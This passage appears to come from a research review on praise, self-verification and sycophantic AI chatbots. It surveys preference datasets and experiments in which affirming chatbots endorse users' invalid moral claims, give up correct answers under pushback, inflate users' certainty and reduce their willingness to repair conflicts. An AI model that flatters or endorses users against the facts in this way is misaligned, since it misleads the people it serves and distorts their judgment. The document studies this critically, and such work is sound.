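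Psychologists call this second tendency negative feedback seeking. It had little to do with overall self-esteem in these experiments. Most people with very low self-esteem could name something they were good at, and most with very high self-esteem could name something they were bad at. In another experiment, 26 students compared a stranger who had praised their worst attribute with one who had criticized it, and 16 preferred to spend time with the critic. The samples are tiny and several of the comparisons just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the exact proportions mean little. Still, someone could plausibly want praise for their jokes and an honest opinion of their singing.

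### What the combined studies found

Kwang and Swann's paper is a meta-analysis of many earlier studies. For each kind of reaction they calculated two correlations. The enhancement effect measures how much better people responded to favorable feedback than to unfavorable feedback, whatever they thought of themselves. The verification effect measures how much that difference depended on their self-view. Zero means no effect. These are the averages after Kwang and Swann removed studies that they thought did not test the theories fairly:

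| Reaction | Enhancement | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General mood after feedback | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All emotional reactions | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Judging how accurate the feedback is | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All judgments about feedback | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Rating how much one wants to see feedback | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Choosing which feedback to see | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Choosing which evaluator to meet | 0.13 | 0.17 |
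| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 0.05 | 0.19 |

How people saw themselves hardly affected their mood after feedback, but it considerably affected whether they believed the feedback. So people with low self-esteem seem to enjoy praise about as much as other people do but to believe it less.

Psychologists often slightly oversimplify this by saying that feelings follow self-enhancement and judgments follow self-verification. When people judged accuracy, the two effects were about equal, and one of Kwang and Swann's own tests favored enhancement. Verification had the larger effect on judgments overall mainly because of studies about how people explain their successes and failures. Emotional reactions also varied. How much people liked the person giving the feedback depended about equally on enhancement (0.34) and verification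 (0.35).

In studies of feedback seeking, enhancement was stronger than verification when people rated how much they wanted to see favorable and unfavorable feedback, but verification was stronger when they had to choose one. The ratings and choices mostly came from different studies with different participants, so something other than the form of the question could explain the difference. Still, the results give preference learning researchers a reason not to assume that ratings and choices measure the same thing.

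The risk of rejection also matters. Kwang and Swann reason that people need relationships to get any feedback at all, so they will want an unflattering but accurate view only from someone who is likely to stay. In one experiment with 50 participants, where the critical evaluator also seemed likely to reject them, people with negative self-views turned to the favorable evaluator even more strongly than other people did (a verification effect of −0.62). Couples show a similar pattern. Dating people were generally happier with partners who thought highly of them, while married people were somewhat closer to spouses who saw their specific strengths and weaknesses as they did. But a spouse's view that someone is cold or worthless threatens the marriage itself, and Kwang and Swann counted studies of such qualities as high-risk.

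This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the marriage result is thin. It comes from five studies, and before Kwang and Swann excluded two others, the low-risk effects were nearly equal, at 0.15 for enhancement and 0.17 for verification. They had a reasonable objection to the excluded study that changed the result most, because it measured what people thought their spouses believed about them, not what the spouses actually believed. But Swann founded one of the two theories, and other researchers might have made different exclusions.

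Kwang and Swann's test of whether one effect was larger than the other also has a statistical problem. They used the variation in results between studies, but calculated their certainty as if each participant were a separate study, which makes small differences look much more reliable than they are. The overall difference for seeking feedback (0.22 for enhancement and 0.25 for verification) could easily be chance. The difference for feelings is much larger and probably real.

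### Pleasure first, doubt later

Ashokkumar and Swann argue in *The Saboteur Within* that people can enjoy a compliment and then reject it because the two reactions take different amounts of thought. A person can enjoy praise just by noticing that it is favorable, but checking whether it fits also requires comparing it with what they believe about themselves.

They describe three studies that support this. In the first, people thought aloud while choosing between a favorable evaluator and an unfavorable one. People with negative self-views were often drawn to the favorable evaluator at first and then grew suspicious. One said that the favorable evaluation "sounds good" but that the unfavorable evaluator seemed "to know more about me". In the second, people who had to choose quickly picked the favorable evaluator regardless of how they saw themselves. People with negative self-views preferred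 the unfavorable evaluator only when they had time to think. In the third, rehearsing a phone number while choosing had the same effect as being rushed.

Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, in *Consistency over flattery*, questioned whether people with low self-esteem really enjoy praise as much as they report. Nearly all the evidence on feelings came from questionnaires, and people may report what they think they should feel or not know what they feel. So Ayduk and colleagues also measured reactions that are harder to control. About 150 students at Berkeley and Harvard gave a speech in a mock job interview. Half a minute in, the two interviewers started either smiling and nodding or frowning and shaking their heads. They then interrupted to say that the speech was clear, or that it could be much clearer.

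On the questionnaires, students reported feeling worse after criticism, regardless of self-esteem. But during the questions after the speech, blood pressure tended to rise more after criticism in students with high self-esteem and more after praise in students with low self-esteem. Students with high self-esteem also looked unhappier in face and posture after criticism than after praise, while those with low self-esteem showed no clear difference. The Harvard students then made collages, which six professional artists judged for creativity. The students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise.

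These results are a fair challenge to the idea that feelings follow self-enhancement alone, but I would not lean on them heavily.

The gap in blood pressure between praised and criticized students with low self-esteem was only marginally significant, and the overall pattern did not reach significance in either university's sample alone. Ayduk and colleagues also acknowledge that blood pressure rises for reasons other than distress. A student with low self-esteem might have been trying to decide whether to believe the interviewers.

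### Experiments in which praise backfires

If people with low self-esteem doubt praise, too much of it might make them feel worse. The best-known evidence is *Positive self-statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009). According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, 68 students spent four minutes writing down their thoughts, and half also told themselves "I am a lovable person" every 15 seconds. Students with low self-esteem felt worse if they repeated the sentence, while those with high self-esteem felt slightly better. In another experiment with 116 students, those with low self-esteem felt worse when they considered only how the sentence was true than when they considered how it was both true and untrue.

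This result has not held up well. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, repeated the comparison with about 225 people, more than three times as many as the original doorbell experiment. Repeating a positive statement made no difference to mood or momentary self-esteem, whether people had low or high self-esteem. A second study of 237 people compared positive statements with writing about one's values and also found no differences. The original groups had only about 17 people each, so the larger replication deserves more weight. Positive statements may well have little effect on anyone.

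Praise from someone else can have a different effect. In *That's not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues studied inflated praise, such as "incredibly beautiful" instead of "beautiful". They first asked 712 adults, mostly parents, to write praise for imaginary children. The adults inflated 33% of their praise for children with low self-esteem, compared with 18% for children with high self-esteem. Parents showed a similar pattern when they gave their own children math exercises at home.

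For the main experiment, 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting at a science museum. Each then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, with inflated praise for the drawing ("incredibly beautiful"), plain praise ("beautiful"), or no comment on its quality. Next the children chose which pictures to draw from four pairs, each with an easy picture and a hard one from which they would learn more. Children with low self-esteem chose fewer hard pictures after inflated praise than after plain praise, and children with high self-esteem chose more. The harmful effect was clear only for children more than 1.3 standard deviations below average in self-esteem, or about one child in ten if scores followed a bell curve.

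The children with low self-esteem rated the painter's inflated note as just as sincere as the plain one, although self-verification theory would suggest that they didn't believe it. Brummelman and colleagues think the inflated praise set a standard the children were afraid they couldn't meet again, though the researchers didn't measure this fear. If this explanation is right, praise can discourage people because they believe it. For example, a user who hears that their first short story is "extraordinary" might put off writing the second.

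Comforting someone can go wrong in a similar way. *You can't always give what you want* (Marigold, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) compared two kinds of support for people with high and low self-esteem. Positive reframing presents a problem as minor, likely to improve or good for the person, as in "at least you learned something." Negative validation conveys that the person's feelings or responses are normal and appropriate, as in "that really sucks." Both examples come from the New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need*. Across six experiments (the count given in Pacific Standard's *Your Gloomy Friends Don't Want Cheering Up*), people with low self-esteem tended to want understanding more than optimism. Medical Xpress' *Not everyone wants cheering up* (2014) reports that the researchers found no evidence that reframing helped people with low self-esteem, and that friends who tried to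 cheer them up often felt worse about themselves.

For the user with the sister, "That sounds humiliating" would be negative validation and "At least now you know where you stand with her" would be reframing. The warm-candid reply therefore starts with what such a user probably wants. But psychologists also use "negative validation" to cover telling people that their actions were reasonable, which comes close to endorsement. So people who prefer negative validation might not be satisfied with a reply that only acknowledges their feelings.

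The failed replication of the lovable-person experiment is a reason to be careful with the other two findings. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat results from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effects. About half of the papers replicated, which is a useful guide to how careful to be. That rate is an average for the field, not a result for these particular experiments, but the praise experiment relies on a fairly modest interaction in one sample of children.

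Some methods may also make praise easier to accept. In *More Than Words*, Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007) had people describe a recent compliment from their partner in more abstract terms. People with low self-esteem then felt as good about the compliment as people with high self-esteem did. Ashokkumar and Swann explain that the method had people write about why their partner admired them, which treats the admiration as a fact. They also suggest agreeing that the person has some faults while pointing out real strengths. They warn that researchers have so far shown only short-term benefits.

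### How the question changes the recorded preference

A developer could ask users which of two replies felt better, which was more accurate, or which assistant they would rather continue with. The research on praise suggests that one person could give three different answers. It concerns feedback about people, mostly from strangers and partners, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. But a simple formula shows how the disagreement could arise:

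score = p − w × (p − v)²

Here p is how favorable a reply is to the user, v is how favorably users see themselves, and w is how much the question makes them care about the match between the two. Suppose the endorsing reply has a p of 2, the warm-candid reply 0 and the blunt reply −1. The user who thinks they are difficult has a v of −1. With invented weights, the scores are:

| Question | w | Endorsing | Warm-candid | Blunt |
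| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which felt better? | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Which would you continue with? | 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Which is more accurate? | 1.5 | −11.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

A different reply scores best on each question, although the user and the replies are the same. Kwang and Swann's results support a weight near zero for mood and larger weights for the other two questions, but they don't establish which of those two should be larger.

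For a user with a high opinion of themselves (v = 2), the endorsing reply wins on all three questions, whatever the weight. A developer who tested the questions mainly on confident people could easily conclude that the wording didn't matter. It would matter for only a minority of users, but they would probably be the ones most at risk from a bad choice.

A person's desire for affirmation therefore varies with the question and the subject, so one number can't represent it. The same user may want praise for their cooking and criticism of their essays. Smaller details can also matter. *Do people want to be flattered or understood?* (Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2013) found that Americans with negative self-views accepted criticism in one experiment and favored praise in another. Seih and colleagues suspect that this was because the first experiment used written comments and the second used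 numerical ratings, which are harder to explain away. But the question also changed, from how accurately an evaluation described the participant to how well the participant felt understood.

If people like praise first and doubt it later, raters who click through comparisons quickly will probably record more of the liking and less of the doubt. Raters other than the user can judge whether a compliment is pleasant, but they don't know whether it fits the user's view of themselves.

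Asking users about accuracy would discourage some flattery, but people can judge the accuracy of comments about themselves only as well as they know themselves. A user who wrongly believes that they are impossible to live with may find "You do push people away" very perceptive. Ashokkumar and Swann warn that the wish for self-verification can lead people to tolerate disparaging spouses and exploitative employers. An assistant that learned to confirm such a user's low opinion of themselves would be sycophantic even if it never complimented them.

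## How much AI users differ in wanting validation

Researchers can get around the problem of wording by having people try several chatbots and choose one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment of this kind with 500 American adults. Each participant described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it briefly with three chatbots, labeled only A, B and C. One affirmed the participant's views, one laid out several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned those views and offered counterarguments. Participants then said which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to.

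A small majority, 54.6%, chose the affirming chatbot. The reported test statistic implies that the other two styles got 25.0% and 20.4%, but not which was more popular. The preference did not clearly depend on the topic or on which chatbot people used first. People who chose the affirming chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging one to call their choice the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to think it gave the most useful advice.

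Some of the 54.6% may have wanted a chatbot only to acknowledge their feelings, not to take their side. I suspect this was a fairly large group, since most of the 54.6% valued their choice for something other than its advice. None of the three chatbots was meant to acknowledge feelings warmly while disagreeing. To make the comparison chatbot properly neutral, the researchers even had a second model call remove any validating or affirming language left in its replies. In the example of the sister, participants could choose something like the endorsing reply, something closer to the blunt reply or a balanced discussion, but nothing like the warm-candid reply.

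In a separate experiment, the same researchers asked 228 people how much various kinds of support would matter to them when discussing a personal situation with someone close to them or with an AI. Participants cared much more about emotional support (understanding and care) from a person than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. The difference was 0.64 for esteem support, which includes validation and recognition of one's strengths, and 0.29 for certainty about what to do next. There was no clear difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

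People say they look to other people for understanding, and then choose the chatbot that they feel understands them. These results are compatible, because someone can want validation less from a chatbot than from a friend and still enjoy getting it from the chatbot. But a developer who relied on a survey of what people want from AI would probably underestimate how many would choose the affirming version.

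### What the preference datasets record

Preference data show a much weaker lean towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between replies:

- In Chatbot Arena, members of the public type their own messages and vote on replies that usually come from two different models.
- In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request.
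- In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four replies. Its purpose is to study how values differ.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade each reply on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly validating it. The model also judged whether the claim was valid, which let them separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. Its judgments matched human labelers' about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred reply was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

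| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The most common result in all three datasets was a tie, meaning that the two replies were equally agreeable and the rater had no chance to show a preference for agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. In the Bradley–Terry model, 59% corresponds to a lead of about 0.36 points, less than half of the 0.85 in the invented example with 70 raters out of 100. These win rates don't reflect only a taste for agreement, because the replies also differed in accuracy, length and style.

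The averages hide large differences between kinds of claims:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Raters in all three datasets preferred agreement with valid factual claims, but they differed on invalid moral claims. A user might insist, for example, that reading a partner's messages in secret is fine because couples shouldn't have secrets. Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply to such claims by 23.4 points, the largest gap in the table, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

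One possible reason they differ so much is that Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, while HH-RLHF workers only pretend to have written the request. The HH-RLHF workers' gap on invalid moral claims was just 3.4 points, as one would expect if Shapira and colleagues are right that people lean more towards agreement when the message is their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that people take cues from the setting about what sort of judgment to make. Someone voting on an open website may pick whichever reply they personally like, while an annotator in a study of values may think about which reply is right.

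Both explanations are plausible, but the datasets also differ in their topics, models and people. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the model that agreed more on moral questions might also have written better. The comparison therefore can't show how much the gap would shrink if the same voters judged other people's messages.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded how open each user seemed to disagreement. Raters preferred validating replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to it. For example, a user who writes "Please don't lecture me, I know I did the right thing" seems less open than one who asks "Was I wrong?" The importance of the claim had no consistent effect. As importance went from low to high, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment.

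These numbers don't measure how much individual raters differ. The small gap in Community Alignment, for example, could arise if one group of raters reliably picks agreement and another, almost as large, reliably picks candor.

### Approval levels off

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a possible explanation for why the lean in the datasets is so small if most people prefer the affirming chatbot. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given added instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The mildly sycophantic version could raise concerns, but only very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version had to agree even when the facts contradicted the user. Each of 200 participants used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working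 week should be standard.

Participants liked the objective version least. They rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust, all on five-point scales. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these measures. In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user keep pushing wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

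The ordinary model already validated users often. It affirmed them in 78% of its replies to the ELEPHANT questions, compared with 50% for the objective version and 94% for both sycophantic versions. Approval therefore seems to rise with validation up to roughly the level of an ordinary assistant, and then level off. This could explain the small gaps in the datasets, where most choices are between two replies that already validate the user about equally. The leveling off could also come from the rating scale, because the strongly sycophantic version's average respect rating was 4.47 out of 5, which left little room for higher scores.

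Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone. People may also have disliked it because it lowered their confidence. Participants became less sure of their opinions in about 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% of those with the ordinary model. In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final drafts didn't differ between versions. However, two short emails were probably too easy a task to reveal much difference.

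A second experiment found a similar pattern for problems more like the row with the sister. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"), describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem that mattered to them with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its normal settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more, felt more drawn to it, and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed messages. The popular model had about the same effects as the validating one.

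Lee gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Still, Hall and Hart's participants favored one chatbot when asked which they would use again and another when asked which taught them more, as the research on praise would suggest. Two experiments on quite different topics also suggest that most people who use an assistant with its normal settings already get about as much validation as they want.

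### Attachment anxiety and chatbot use

Of the three traits described earlier, attachment anxiety is the one researchers have most clearly linked to chatbot use. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analyzed chat histories from 105 of them. One item on its anxiety questionnaire is "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner", so a high score partly reflects reassurance seeking.

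Users with more attachment anxiety were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.40. For example, they agreed more that they felt emotionally understood by it and felt relief after discussing personal matters with it. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 63% of users with above-average attachment anxiety are also above average in emotional engagement. Anxious users also trusted ChatGPT's information more, while avoidant users trusted it less. About 39% of all participants found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and anxious users were more likely to feel this way.

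Anxious users did not send more messages, though, and most of their messages were ordinary. Wang and colleagues read 100 messages from highly anxious users and 100 from highly avoidant ones. Homework and technical help made up 59% of the anxious users' messages and 77% of the avoidant users'. Self-expression made up 13% and 7%, respectively, but these figures understate the difference because the category covers very different messages. In one, an anxious user wrote "Can you please love me?" In another, an avoidant user asked what they would look like as a character in a Ghibli film.

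The study's language analysis covered only messages of fewer than 20 words, to avoid text that users had pasted in, so it would leave out the message about the sister. Anxious users also reported changing their behavior more because of ChatGPT, but those questions were about writing, learning and professional communication, so the answers don't show that anxious users are quicker to act on personal advice. The most important limit is that Wang and colleagues measured how people felt about ChatGPT, not which replies they preferred. Anxious users might become just as engaged with an assistant that was kind to them but often disagreed.

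Whether people see the chatbot as human may also matter. *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults by Heng and Zhang. People with more attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back, partly because they had stronger emotional bonds with the chatbot. But the link between anxiety and problematic use was significant only among people who tended to see AI as human, for instance by agreeing that "I think AI is alive".

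Heng and Zhang surveyed each person only once, so heavy use might have made some people more anxious about their relationships. Researchers also disagree about whether to call such use an addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a behavioral addiction. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a high score for problematic use as a diagnosis.

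People with an avoidant attachment style may want something from a chatbot other than to hear that they are right. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven undergraduates who were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT regularly. Three described themselves as securely attached, three as avoidant, and one as a mixture. The secure students confided in people as well as using ChatGPT. Avoidant students used it so they wouldn't have to confide in anyone, and one called it "a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being". They seemed to value a listener they couldn't burden or disappoint.

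Seven interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and none was with an anxiously attached student. But they suggest how Wang and colleagues' avoidant users could distrust ChatGPT and still talk to it about their feelings. Such users might be happy with the blunt reply.

### People who welcome affirmation and people who complain about it

Circumstances can make affirmation valuable to people whatever their attachment style. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Several participants who valued a chatbot's affirmation had few other places to get it. Some had not come out, and some said their friends or community would not understand. Others found chatbots "too pro-me", or worried that an assistant that only tells people what they want to hear would mean "never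 questioning your own behavior and patterns".

The LGBTQ+ participants were not heavier users overall. Averaged over 15 situations where someone might want advice, they were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot, though the uncertainty range just includes zero. Belonging to a group that often faces rejection didn't by itself make people turn to chatbots, and having nobody else to ask seems to have mattered more. The survey was small, with only 13 people in the comparison group, so it is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

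The largest collection of user comments comes from Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026). For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, they collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, using search terms related to sycophancy. They estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.5% expressed serious concern. Another 8% was about instructions for reducing it.

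These estimates are weak evidence of an even split because they come from lists of words. A sarcastic "I love how everything I say is genius" could easily count as praise. People who post about sycophancy on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical users, and most of the discussion fell into neither group.

The comments do show what people on each side care about. Those who welcomed affirmation were often dealing with trauma or a difficult relationship, had low self-esteem, or lacked supportive people in their lives. Some said it helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis. These comments are consistent with the finding that people with low self-esteem enjoy praise about as much as others do, though a forum comment can't show whether the praise helped them later.

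Complaints ranged from irritation to serious harm. Some users were tired of reading compliments before every answer. One tested ChatGPT with bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Another lost all motivation for a project after deciding that ChatGPT's encouragement had been flattery, which is roughly what one would expect if people enjoy praise first and doubt it later. A user with anxiety would ask for statistics about illnesses, which ChatGPT supplied without question, and the user's anxiety spiraled. Despite having asked for the statistics, this user wished that ChatGPT had pushed back, but a record of the conversation would not show that.

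People can also have both reactions at once. The title of Caddy (2026), *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, comes from a user who recognized the flattery and enjoyed it anyway.

### Differences between people and between situations

The same person may also want validation on some days and not on others. Hobbs and colleagues quote one participant who thought chatbots were "pandering" and another who disliked their tendency to act as a "yes man", yet both were also among the participants who saw a chatbot as an affirming outlet for venting frustrations. Someone annoyed by compliments on a spreadsheet may well want a kind word after a row with their sister.

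The 54.6% rate of choosing the affirming chatbot, like the 70–30 split among raters, could reflect fixed tastes or passing circumstances. An experiment in which each person chooses once can't separate the two.

Asking everyone to choose again, about a different problem, would distinguish them. If people have fixed tastes, they will all make the same choice twice. If only circumstances matter, so that everyone has the same 54.6% chance of choosing the affirming chatbot, about half will (0.546² + 0.454² ≈ 0.50). In general,

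share making the same choice twice = p² + (1 − p)² + 2V

Here p is the overall share choosing the affirming chatbot, and V is the variance between people in how likely they are to choose it. The formula assumes that a person's two choices are related only through their general taste. Suppose (the number is invented) that 70% of people made the same choice twice. V would then be about 0.10, and its square root, the standard deviation, would be about 0.31, so people's chances of choosing the affirming chatbot would typically be about 31 percentage points above or below the average of 54.6%. People would differ a lot, but many would still choose differently from one problem to the next.

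None of the studies above reports this figure, and they offer only rough clues about situations. Raters favoured agreement more when users seemed closed to disagreement and, in Chatbot Arena, when users made invalid moral claims. But users who make such claims may differ from other users, so this evidence mixes differences between people with differences between situations. The topic of conversation made no clear difference in the experiment with three chatbots, although all of its topics were personal.

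The situation also slightly affects how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Participants in one of Rehani and colleagues' experiments rated chatbots as 0.26 standard deviations more sycophantic in conversations about personal problems than in moral ones. The chatbot's instructions had about nine times as large an effect. However, participants were judging other people's conversations, and someone can notice sycophancy without minding it.

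The largest gap is that no study appears to relate excessive reassurance seeking or rejection sensitivity, the traits that seem most relevant, to a choice between validating and candid replies. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which anxiously attached people sought more reassurance from chatbots, but someone can seek reassurance and still prefer the warm-candid reply to the endorsing one. Experiments on the harms of sycophantic AI have tested whether traits such as agreeableness change the effects, but those traits are not close substitutes for reassurance seeking or rejection sensitivity.

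The direction of the result is hard to predict. A rejection-sensitive user might take "I don't think one cruel joke is reason enough" as a sign that the assistant had turned against them, and choose the endorsing reply to avoid that feeling. But people who seek reassurance excessively often listen carefully for insincerity, and an assistant that agrees at once may not convince them. They might find the endorsing reply the most comforting and the warm-candid reply the most believable, so their choice would depend on which quality they were asked to judge.

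A study could test this by measuring these traits and then having people bring several of their own problems to an assistant over a few weeks. For each problem, they would choose between endorsing, warm-candid and blunt replies, and say which felt best and which they believed. They could also judge replies to a few strangers' problems, to show how much their preferences depend on the problem being their own. If reassurance seekers chose endorsement for nearly every problem, the preference would depend mainly on the person. If they chose it only when they feared losing someone, an assistant that had learned that they always want endorsement would usually be wrong.

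## What validating AI does to wellbeing, and to whom

The endorsing reply may help the people who choose it, harm them or make little difference. Several large randomized experiments have tested this, and their results depend a lot on what the validating chatbot is compared with. A chatbot that takes the user's side can look harmful next to one that criticizes the user, but much less so next to a neutral one. For someone with nobody else to talk to, it may even look good.

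### After one conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's endorsement affects people in a conflict. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people in the United States recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologize, try to improve things or change their own behavior.

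In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?" and read a single reply. Reddit users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong. The table compares people who got endorsement with people who got disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
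| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

For people discussing their own quarrels, belief in being right averaged about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after endorsement, a large difference for one short conversation. The effect on willingness to repair the relationship was about half as big. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

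One possible reason is that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In the sister example, the endorsing reply mentions her only as someone who did wrong, while the warm-candid reply suggests calling her.

Tone mattered much less. In one experiment, half of the replies were warm and informal and half were machine-like, but tone had no significant effect on either outcome, whether or not the reply endorsed the person's actions. This is encouraging for the warm-candid reply, because it suggests that a kind tone doesn't by itself make people surer that they were right. However, the experiment varied friendliness, which isn't quite the same as acknowledging that someone feels humiliated.

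People also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot slightly more, and said they were more likely to come back. They trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but being told this didn't noticeably weaken the effect of endorsement on their judgment.

The main limit of these experiments is that they compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues also tried neutral replies, but people often took them as implicit agreement. Another limit is that nobody knows who was right in the real quarrels. If a participant's sister really had been stealing from their father, the disapproving chatbot misled them. Greater confidence was more clearly a mistake in the imagined conflicts, where Reddit users had agreed that the poster was wrong.

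Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which also contains the experiment where 54.6% of people chose the affirming chatbot. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one or the other. The affirming chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproval making people reconsider. But the two studies measured different things, and someone can become surer of their own conduct without blaming the other person more.

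*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, on political conversations with chatbots. In the first, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026), 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, one that questioned them, or the ordinary model, while a control group discussed cats and dogs. Across the experiments, validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

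Their third experiment is especially relevant to the difference between the endorsing and warm-candid replies. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the person's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving any facts. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, and the validation made the conversation enjoyable. If personal advice works the same way, an assistant could keep much of what people enjoy without distorting their judgment. But personal advice may work differently, because a chatbot can produce plenty of facts about gun control and knows almost nothing about the sister. Validation might therefore have more influence on someone's views in a family quarrel.

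### Three weeks of affirmation

Experiments with repeated conversations are more informative about wellbeing, because people usually ask for advice more than once. Ibrahim and colleagues began with two short experiments that suggested what to look for. In the first, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot. The affirming one gave them more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), more esteem support (0.73) and more certainty (0.39), but no more useful information. In the second, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt less need to talk the matter through further (0.26).

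The researchers then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics were deliberately ones where the person might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so affirmation probably did more harm here than it would in ordinary use. These are the differences between the affirming and neutral groups:

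| Outcome | Affirming group, in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
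| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

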